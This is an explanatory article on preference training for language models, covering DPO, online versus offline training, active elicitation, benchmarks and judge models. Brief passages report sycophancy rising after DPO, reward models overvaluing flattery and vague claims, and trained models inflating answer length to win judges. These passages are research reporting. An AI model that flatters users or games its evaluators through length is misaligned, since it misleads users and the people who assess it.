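# Active preference elicitation for instruction-following in language models

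## Preference training and where its comparisons come from

Preference training is a stage in developing chat assistants in which a language model learns from judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It normally follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers use comparisons because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

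Many training runs use comparisons collected in advance. In others, the model writes new answers as it learns, and a judge compares them. In active preference elicitation, the training procedure also steers which answers the model produces, or which pairs the judge sees, with the aim that the model learns more from each verdict than it would from a verdict on a random pair. The phrase appears in the subtitle of *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers often test the approach on instruction following, the open-ended requests that people type into an assistant, most of which have no single correct answer.

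### One instruction, two answers

Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*, an online view of a public dataset of graded answers, includes responses to the request "could you answer questions as if you are Shrek". Vicuna-33B, an open chat model, agreed to do its best in the voice of the green ogre and invited the user to go ahead. Google's chatbot Bard replied only "Ogre." OpenAI's GPT-4, grading from 1 to 5, gave Vicuna's answer a 5 and Bard's a 1.

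A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. It is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The pair records the order of the responses but not the size of the gap between them, which was four points in GPT-4's scores for these two answers and might have been half a point for two others.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference training also needs a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to compare against, which is usually a frozen copy of the model taken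 after supervised fine-tuning.

### From verdicts to a reward

Most methods assume that a hidden score $r(x,y)$ lies behind the verdicts. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The model can therefore account for judges who disagree or change their minds, as long as they do so mostly when the scores are close. It cannot represent circular preferences, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities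 unchanged, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers typically build it from the fine-tuned language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. In the classical recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the policy to maximise

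$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that were improbable under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began, and a low one lets it chase reward.

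Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to the text judged in its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. But the penalty also makes the policy less likely to try responses that no judge has yet assessed, some of which may be better than anything in the data.

### Direct preference optimization

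RLHF needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop, which makes it compute-intensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither. Its derivation is short, and much of the later work on exploration modifies the result.

It begins from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

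$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. It is optimal because the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

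The formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can be turned around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is the probability of a verdict in terms of two policies, with no reward model in sight. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking for the parameters that make the observed verdicts most likely yields the DPO loss for one pair:

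$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that are more probable under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and negative for those that are less probable.

Suppose that, for the Shrek pair, training has raised the log-probability of Vicuna's answer from −40 under the reference policy to −38 under the current one, and lowered that of "Ogre." from −9 to −10. The log-ratios are +2 and −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the margin between them is 0.3, and $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$. The loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$, down from $\log 2 = 0.693$ before training, when the two policies were identical.

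If $\beta$ were 0.5, the same shift in probabilities would produce a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by about 4.5 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. $\beta$ plays the same role here as in the earlier penalty, since a small $\beta$ means the policy has to move much further from the reference before the loss flattens out.

"Ogre." is still far more probable than the other response, with a log-probability of −10 against −38, as short strings nearly always are. The loss depends on how far each probability has moved from the reference, so the policy can count as ordering the pair correctly even if it would still produce the worse answer more often.

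The size of each update also depends on the margin. Training raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the example, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is 0.426, down from 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.574 if the policy had the order wrong by the same margin. A pair that the policy already separates widely in the right order contributes almost nothing, which is one reason to select pairs carefully.

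### Who writes, who chooses, who judges

The DPO loss can use any pair of responses, whether or not they come from the model being trained. This made the method popular for learning from stored data, but it also leaves open where the comparisons should come from. People tend to use the word "active" without separating three questions: who writes the responses, who chooses which ones to compare, and who judges the comparison.

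Training procedures range from offline to fully online, depending on which model writes the responses and when. In offline training, the responses are fixed in advance, and other models have often written them. In iterative training, the current model writes a new batch at the start of each of a few rounds. In fully online training, the model writes new responses at every update, so the data are always on-policy, meaning sampled from its current version. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with one number, $s$, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline training has $s = \infty$ and fully online training has $s = 1$. The paper's "semi-online" settings of 5, 10 and 100 potentially refresh the model far more often than the usual iterative scheme. In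 its experiments, on-policy data gave large gains over offline training, but a small $s$ does not by itself make a procedure active.

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish online interaction (acting with the latest policy and learning from the result at once) from active exploration (selecting responses so that the resulting experience improves the policy most). They find that most earlier methods lack at least part of one or the other. Online AI feedback, a procedure by Guo and colleagues that the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, is a clear example of online interaction without active exploration. At every training step, the current model produces two responses and a language model picks the better one. Any novelty in those responses comes from ordinary random sampling, which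 is passive exploration.

Liu and colleagues list several methods with the opposite combination. These methods pick comparisons carefully, using a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, but take all the responses from a fixed model or dataset. They cannot find a good answer that this source never provides.

| Procedure | Who writes the responses | Who chooses the pair | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
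| Offline DPO on UltraFeedback | Other models, once | A rule fixed before training | GPT-4, once |
| Online AI feedback | The current policy, at every update | Nobody: two random samples | A language model |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy of the policy, refreshed every 5 to 100 updates | A rule: highest against lowest score | A reward model |
| Self-exploring language models | The latest policy in each of three rounds, alongside two stored responses | A rule: best against worst of the three | PairRM, a small ranking model |
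| Active reward learning with a fixed writer | A model that training never updates | An uncertainty-aware reward model | A person or a stand-in |

Zhang and colleagues' method, in the fourth row, is active in how it generates responses, because an extra term in the training loss changes what the model is likely to produce in the next round. Its rule for choosing pairs looks no more active than the one in the third row. Active elicitation can thus enter through either the responses or the selection of pairs, and evidence for one approach is not evidence for the other.

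The oracle is whatever answers the comparison queries. It may be a person, a reward model, another language model or the model being trained. The label budget is the number of comparisons the oracle can be asked to judge, and selection matters because this budget is limited. In the semi-online row, the reward model scores every candidate before the rule keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so selection shapes the training data but saves no labels. When labels cost money, the comparisons have to be chosen before they are labelled. This requires an acquisition rule, which is a formula for selecting, from unlabelled candidates, the comparisons to send to the oracle.

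How poor the responses can acceptably be also depends on who judges them. Liu and colleagues contrast paid annotators with the users of a live product. An annotator can compare two poor answers without harm if the verdict is informative, but a user wants help and is poorly served by every weak response shown so that the model can learn.

### The prompts and the yardsticks

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the source of the Shrek pair, supplies the prompts for much of this research. Its 63,967 instructions come from six public datasets, including shared ChatGPT conversations, questions that invite false answers and conventional language tasks. For each instruction, the researchers collected one answer from each of four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then saw the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty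 and helpfulness. The pool deliberately mixed strong and weak models. In Stanford AIMS Lab's tabulation, GPT-4's own answers average 4.50, while those of Pythia-12B, a much weaker model, average 2.60. A model that trains offline on these pairs therefore learns largely from contrasts between other systems' answers, some much better than its own and some much worse.

DPO-style training commonly uses a binarised version with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of what this simplification hides, re-scored 500 of the pairs. Two general-purpose reward models matched the stored order on 73.0% and 74.6% of them, while a scorer trained for safety matched it on only 45.2%. Even judges with broadly similar aims would therefore reverse about a quarter of the labels. An online method can keep only the prompts and discard the stored answers and labels, in which case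 its oracle's preferences replace GPT-4's.

Researchers mostly measure the result with two automatic benchmarks. One, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities as a percentage, so the opponent would score 50% against itself.

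The raw figure rewards length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo itself to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

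Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the opponent, $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\Delta$ the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. Because the tanh function levels off, each further increase in the length difference has a smaller effect. The length-controlled win rate is the fitted formula's prediction with the length term set to zero. It estimates how the model would have fared if its answers had been as long as the opponent's. The concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo have length-controlled win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the opponent's, rises from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across models, controlling for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous assistants, from 0.94 to 0.98.

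*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 usually grades each turn out of 10, without comparing it to another model's answer, and the final score is the mean of the 160 grades. Excluding ties, GPT-4's grades on first turns agreed with human experts' preferences in 85% of cases, while experts agreed with each other in 81%. However, grading answers one at a time can miss subtle differences, and with so few questions, sampling error could account for a small gap between two methods. The second turns also test how well a model handles follow-up requests, which UltraFeedback does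 not train directly because all of its conversations are single-turn.

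## Letting the model generate the responses it is trained on

In the simplest form of online preference training, the current model writes both answers in every comparison. One pass through the loop has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a fixed collection.
2. Sample two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current policy $\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x)$.
3. Ask the oracle which response is better, which gives a preference pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$.
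4. Take one gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair, producing $\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}$, and return to step 1.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tested this loop with a language model as the oracle. The parameters $\theta$ affect the loss both by setting the probabilities of the two responses and by determining which responses the model samples. Guo and colleagues differentiate only through the probabilities, and treat the samples and the oracle's verdict as fixed data. Each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, but no part of the gradient steers the model towards responses that would make the next comparison more informative. Exploration is therefore passive, and this loop is the baseline for active methods to improve on.

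The loop also needs many judgments. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the model's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 updates, or some 256,000 samples. A language model can judge that many, but it is too many for a single user whose tastes the model is meant to learn.

### When the best answer is missing

A fixed dataset can fail because of poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out kinds of response a good policy would give. In a simplified version of the earlier Shrek request, only three answers are possible: "Ogre.", a plain "Yes, I can do that", and a reply fully in character. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and their hidden rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives them probabilities of 23.5%, 37.2% and 39.3%.

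Now suppose that the stored comparisons involve only the first two answers. They then determine only the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, however many comparisons there are. DPO correctly moves this ratio to about 1.59 in favour of the plain "Yes", but the probability of the in-character reply remains undetermined. A policy that gives this reply 1% of the time has the same loss as one that gives it 90% of the time, as long as the other two answers keep the same ratio. The stored data would also be the same if the third answer were an insult with a reward of −3.

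The online loop finds the missing comparison by chance. Two samples from the starting policy include exactly one in-character reply 9.5% of the time. That reply beats "Ogre." 95% of the time and the plain answer 88% of the time. Each win raises its probability, and once that probability reaches 39%, almost half of all pairs compare it with a different answer. But if its starting probability were one in a million, the loop would need to draw about 500,000 pairs on average to get the first useful one. Passive exploration can amplify answers the model already gives occasionally, but it is very slow to find answers the model almost never gives.

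In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues use coverage to analyse how online reinforcement learning differs from offline methods such as DPO. Earlier work had presented the two as equivalent because both start from the same stored preferences.

### Online against offline versions of the same loss

Guo and colleagues compared online and offline training with three losses. All three depend on the gap $h$, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, all divided by $\beta$. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as the gap widens, but more and more slowly. Identity policy optimisation (IPO) minimises $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which increases as the gap moves away from $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$ in either direction. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) minimises $\max(0, 1 - \beta h)$, which falls as the gap widens until $\beta h$ reaches 1,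 then stays at zero.

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models in the study. The offline runs used stored responses that humans had already judged. In the online runs, the policy generated new responses and the much larger PaLM 2-L judged them. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Human raters compared the resulting models and scored their responses from 1 to 5.

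| Task | Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

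On TL;DR, offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising. The model trained with online DPO gave much longer answers, which raters tend to favour, but its answers still scored higher for quality than the other methods' when Guo and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

These differences are large, but in the online runs the model wrote the responses and a strong language model also replaced the human judges. When Guo and colleagues used the weaker PaLM 2-XS as the judge, online DPO won only 35.8% of comparisons with offline DPO on TL;DR, according to Gemini Pro. It won 46.7% with the medium-sized PaLM 2-S as the judge and 82.1% with PaLM 2-L. Fresh responses with a weak judge therefore did no better than stored responses with human verdicts, and the table alone doesn't show how much of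 the gain came from having the model write the responses.

### Why offline training falls behind

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the source of preferences constant by using a "golden" preference model in place of human judgment throughout. They trained this 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons, then used it to relabel the stored pairs in four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side conversations from Chatbot Arena.

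The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs, using the IPO loss. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, then used that model to label fresh samples from the policy and trained the policy on them with the same loss. Both methods therefore relied on the same golden labels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online learner benefits from observing true rewards for its own actions. Here it had only an imperfect model of the golden labels, so its advantage was far from guaranteed.

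Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against a fixed, strong opponent, with the golden model as judge, and plotted it against the KL divergence from the starting policy. Win rates for both online and offline training rose at first and then fell, because each method was optimising a stand-in for the golden model's preferences. At the same divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summarisation and helpfulness. It did better even though Tang and colleagues tried a wide range of settings for the offline method and only one configuration for the online method.

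They then tested five possible explanations, starting with coverage. They saved every pair from an online run, along with the preference model's labels, and trained an offline policy on the saved data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the same starting point and data give the same updates. Shuffling the pairs keeps the coverage identical, but each pair no longer matches the stage of training that produced it. Training on the shuffled data hardly helped on most datasets and came close to the online result only on Chatbot Arena. So a model can learn poorly from a dataset that contains all the right responses if it sees them at the wrong stage of training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, however, which suggests that the responses can be slightly out of date.

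The second explanation was that the stored responses were not good enough. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy. In theory, the offline optimum should improve on the policy that generated the data, but this assumes that the policy gives some probability to every possible response. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the prediction fails because a real policy effectively covers only a small part of the possible responses.

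Another possibility was that offline policies are poor at telling good answers from bad, but a policy's accuracy at this did not predict the quality of what it wrote. A policy can act as a classifier by predicting that the response with the higher implicit reward will win. The separate preference models were more accurate, at roughly 70% to 90% on their training data, against a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. On the stored pairs, however, offline policies reached 60% to 70%, while online policies, which wrote better answers, stayed slightly below 50%. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

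The loss allows this split because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. A policy can widen the gap while making the winner less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls even more. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the stored winners fell in every kind of run, and fell most in the offline ones. Since probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability goes to responses outside the stored pairs, which no judge has compared. In the online loop, the policy soon samples such responses and the judge compares them. Although the online policies wrote good responses, they were no better than chance at ranking pairs of their own samples.

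Tang and colleagues tested whether the contrast between winner and loser caused the gap between online and offline training by using a loss that only raises the probability of the winner. The gap remained on every dataset except Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains much more of the gap than it did with IPO.

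The last explanation was the size of the policy. Enlarging it from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online training and the shuffled data on two of the three tasks. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. These models are small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether these gaps disappear at larger sizes.

Data close to the starting policy did help offline training. Tang and colleagues built one dataset by pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from an online policy after 800 updates, and another by pairing responses from the 800-update policy with responses from the 4,000-update one. Both contain clear contrasts in quality, but the first worked better because its labels compare responses that the model might produce at the start of training. The original stored pairs were also hard to beat,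 probably because supervised fine-tuning had already used the same responses as examples.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of outdated responses by varying the number of updates $s$ between refreshes of the generating model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model. In the offline condition, the starting version of the model generated all the responses, so the comparison isolates the effect of refreshing the generator.

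The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from crowdsourced user prompts. The experiments also included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses and favours those that score above the group's average.

| Training | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
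| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

LC stands for length-controlled win rate. The column headings in the paper's main results table conflict with another of its tables. The order here follows the second table and also fits the format of the error estimates.

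With the GPT-4 Turbo judge, offline DPO achieved a little under half of online DPO's AlpacaEval improvement, while refreshing the generator every ten updates ($s = 10$) achieved nearly all of it. The difference between 81.6 and 83.1 is about the size of the sampling error, and $s = 5$ did no better than $s = 10$ on AlpacaEval. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless. Between refreshes, the model can also generate responses for many prompts in parallel instead of waiting for each update. At $s = 100$, however, instruction-following training was too unstable with the chosen settings, although the same interval worked well for mathematics problems with checkable answers.

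The AlpacaEval scores probably overstate how much better the model became. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online-trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without further training, but it trailed the larger model on Arena-Hard by 50.4 to 56.4. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts avoided this loss, giving 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

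Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of how varied its samples are. Entropy fell steeply during online and semi-online training on mathematics, and less steeply on instruction following, where rewards are graded instead of right or wrong. Falling entropy is a problem for passive exploration because a nearly deterministic model produces two similar answers and learns little from comparing them. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not reliably keep entropy stable.

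More recent results on the UltraFeedback prompts show the same pattern, with smaller numbers. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B from a supervised checkpoint. Offline DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 12.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 5.12 on MT-Bench. With three rounds in which the model wrote new responses and a reward model judged them, the results were 19.9% and 5.40.

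### When a model's own answers are poor material

On-policy responses are not always the better training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared UltraFeedback's stored responses with responses from the model being trained, using PairRM to label both sets. After one iteration of DPO, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows.

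| Model | Before training | Stored responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (supervised checkpoint) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama had already gone through extensive instruction tuning, and its own responses were three times as useful to it as other models' responses. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' responses as from its own. Sun and colleagues explain the difference with two stages of training, in which a model first needs diverse responses to learn what the judge prefers, and later high-quality responses close to what it already writes.

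Zephyr's second iteration supports this account. After a first iteration on stored responses, a second on Zephyr's own responses raised the score from 20.8 to 33.3, while a second on stored responses raised it only to 23.8. The coverage example suggests why the order matters. If a model rarely writes good answers, most of its pairs compare two poor ones, and stored answers from stronger models show it better answers sooner. Once it can write good answers itself, its own samples are more useful. Phi-2's results are harder to interpret because all its scores stayed between 4 and 7.

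This contradicts Tang and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. Their starting policy had already learned to imitate the stored responses, so it could improve less from training on them again.

### What open recipes do

Developers who publish their full training recipes have only partly adopted on-policy pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024) added responses from its own supervised model to a pool of other models' responses before DPO. This mixture improved average benchmark performance over using other models' responses alone. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes this practice of generating on-policy data once and mixing it with existing datasets as a compromise between the benefits of on-policy data and practical constraints. Because the responses are not regenerated as the model trains, they are on-policy only at the first update.

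*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of fully open models, describes a method even further from the online loop. The developers built 200,000 preference pairs for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, without sampling any answers from it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. No judge compared them, because the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. Further supervised training on Qwen3-32B's answers had made the model worse, but preference training on the same answers paired with poor ones improved it.

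That is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' result that a strong contrast helps little when both responses are far from the starting policy. The Qwen answers may not have been so far from the starting policy, since much of Olmo 3 Think's supervised data came from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. The experiments also differ in loss, model size and task, and neither was run in the other's setting.

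The pairs behind the non-reasoning version are more varied. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. It also reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training on the delta pairs alone increased this behaviour more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Relying on a single pair of writers may also limit performance. In one comparison in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a wide range of writer pairs gave an average benchmark gain of 1.45%, against 0.55% for single pairs, though both gains are small.

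Olmo 3 trains on its own responses in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The Think version writes a group of responses to each of about 105,000 prompts. Automatic checks score the responses to mathematics, code and precise-instruction prompts, and a language model scores open-ended chat. This stage brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, so the developers treat training on off-policy pairs as preparation for online training. The stage removes prompts whose responses all received the same reward, and a step called "active sampling" keeps the batches full. Despite its name, this step saves no labels, because the responses are scored before any prompts are removed.

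## Who answers the model's queries

Online training produces more comparisons than people can easily judge, so most experiments use a model as the oracle. The policy then learns that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

### People and their substitutes

Human verdicts are the standard that other oracles are meant to reproduce. They are expensive and slow to collect, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that these constraints can also lower their quality. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) gives three reasons why raters disagree: they use subjective criteria, weigh the same criteria differently and overlook small differences between answers. Some annotators are more reliable than others, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of annotator as part of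 the query.

PairRM, the ranking model that supplied labels in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, has 0.4 billion parameters. It reads a prompt with two answers and estimates which is better, whereas a reward model scores one answer at a time. Ranking seven answers therefore takes seven passes through a reward model but 21 through PairRM if it compares every pair. Each PairRM pass takes little compute, however, because the model is a twentieth the size of a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model.

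Both types of model learn from earlier verdicts and can pick up accidental patterns in them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes three features that such models tend to overvalue: excessive agreement with the user, long but uninformative text, and vague claims.

A language-model judge needs no special training. It receives written instructions along with the answers, and usually writes a short justification before its score or verdict. Developers can change what it rewards by rewriting the instructions, but its judgments can depend heavily on the wording. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried two five-point scales with the same model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the scale added a point for each separate merit, but on only 26.6% when the scale offered a choice of quality levels. A result so far below 50% probably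 reflects many tied scores.

Scores can also bunch together at the top. In an experiment in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 samples, so its scores could not distinguish most of them. Checking a judge on a few examples can also overstate how well it agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports tuning a judge's instructions until it matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases on a small subset of code repositories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them in 51.9% of cases.

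| Oracle | Input | Output | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A prompt and two answers | A preference or a tie | Wages and waiting time | Disagreement, missed differences |
| PairRM | A prompt and two answers | A relative score | One small-model pass per pair | Biases in its training labels |
| Large reward model | A prompt and one answer | A number | One large-model pass per answer | Overvaluing length, flattery and vagueness |
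| Language-model judge | Instructions, a prompt, one or two answers | A written judgment with a score or verdict | Generating text, often several times per answer | Sensitivity to wording and order, bunched scores |
| The model itself | As for a language-model judge | As for a language-model judge | The same text generation, but no second model | The same errors, plus blind spots it shares with its own answers |

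### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and two small sets of human-derived examples. One contained 3,200 instructions with highly ranked human answers. The other contained 1,630 examples of judging. To make these, a fine-tuned version of the model wrote justifications and scores for human answers, and the researchers kept those whose order matched human rankings. Supervised training on both sets produced the first model, $M_1$. Each later round had four steps:

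1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the seed examples. In the main experiments this was a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, although the model in training can also do it.
2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average is the answer's score.
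4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

The first round gave 3,964 pairs for training $M_2$, and the second gave 6,942 for $M_3$.

| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
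| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

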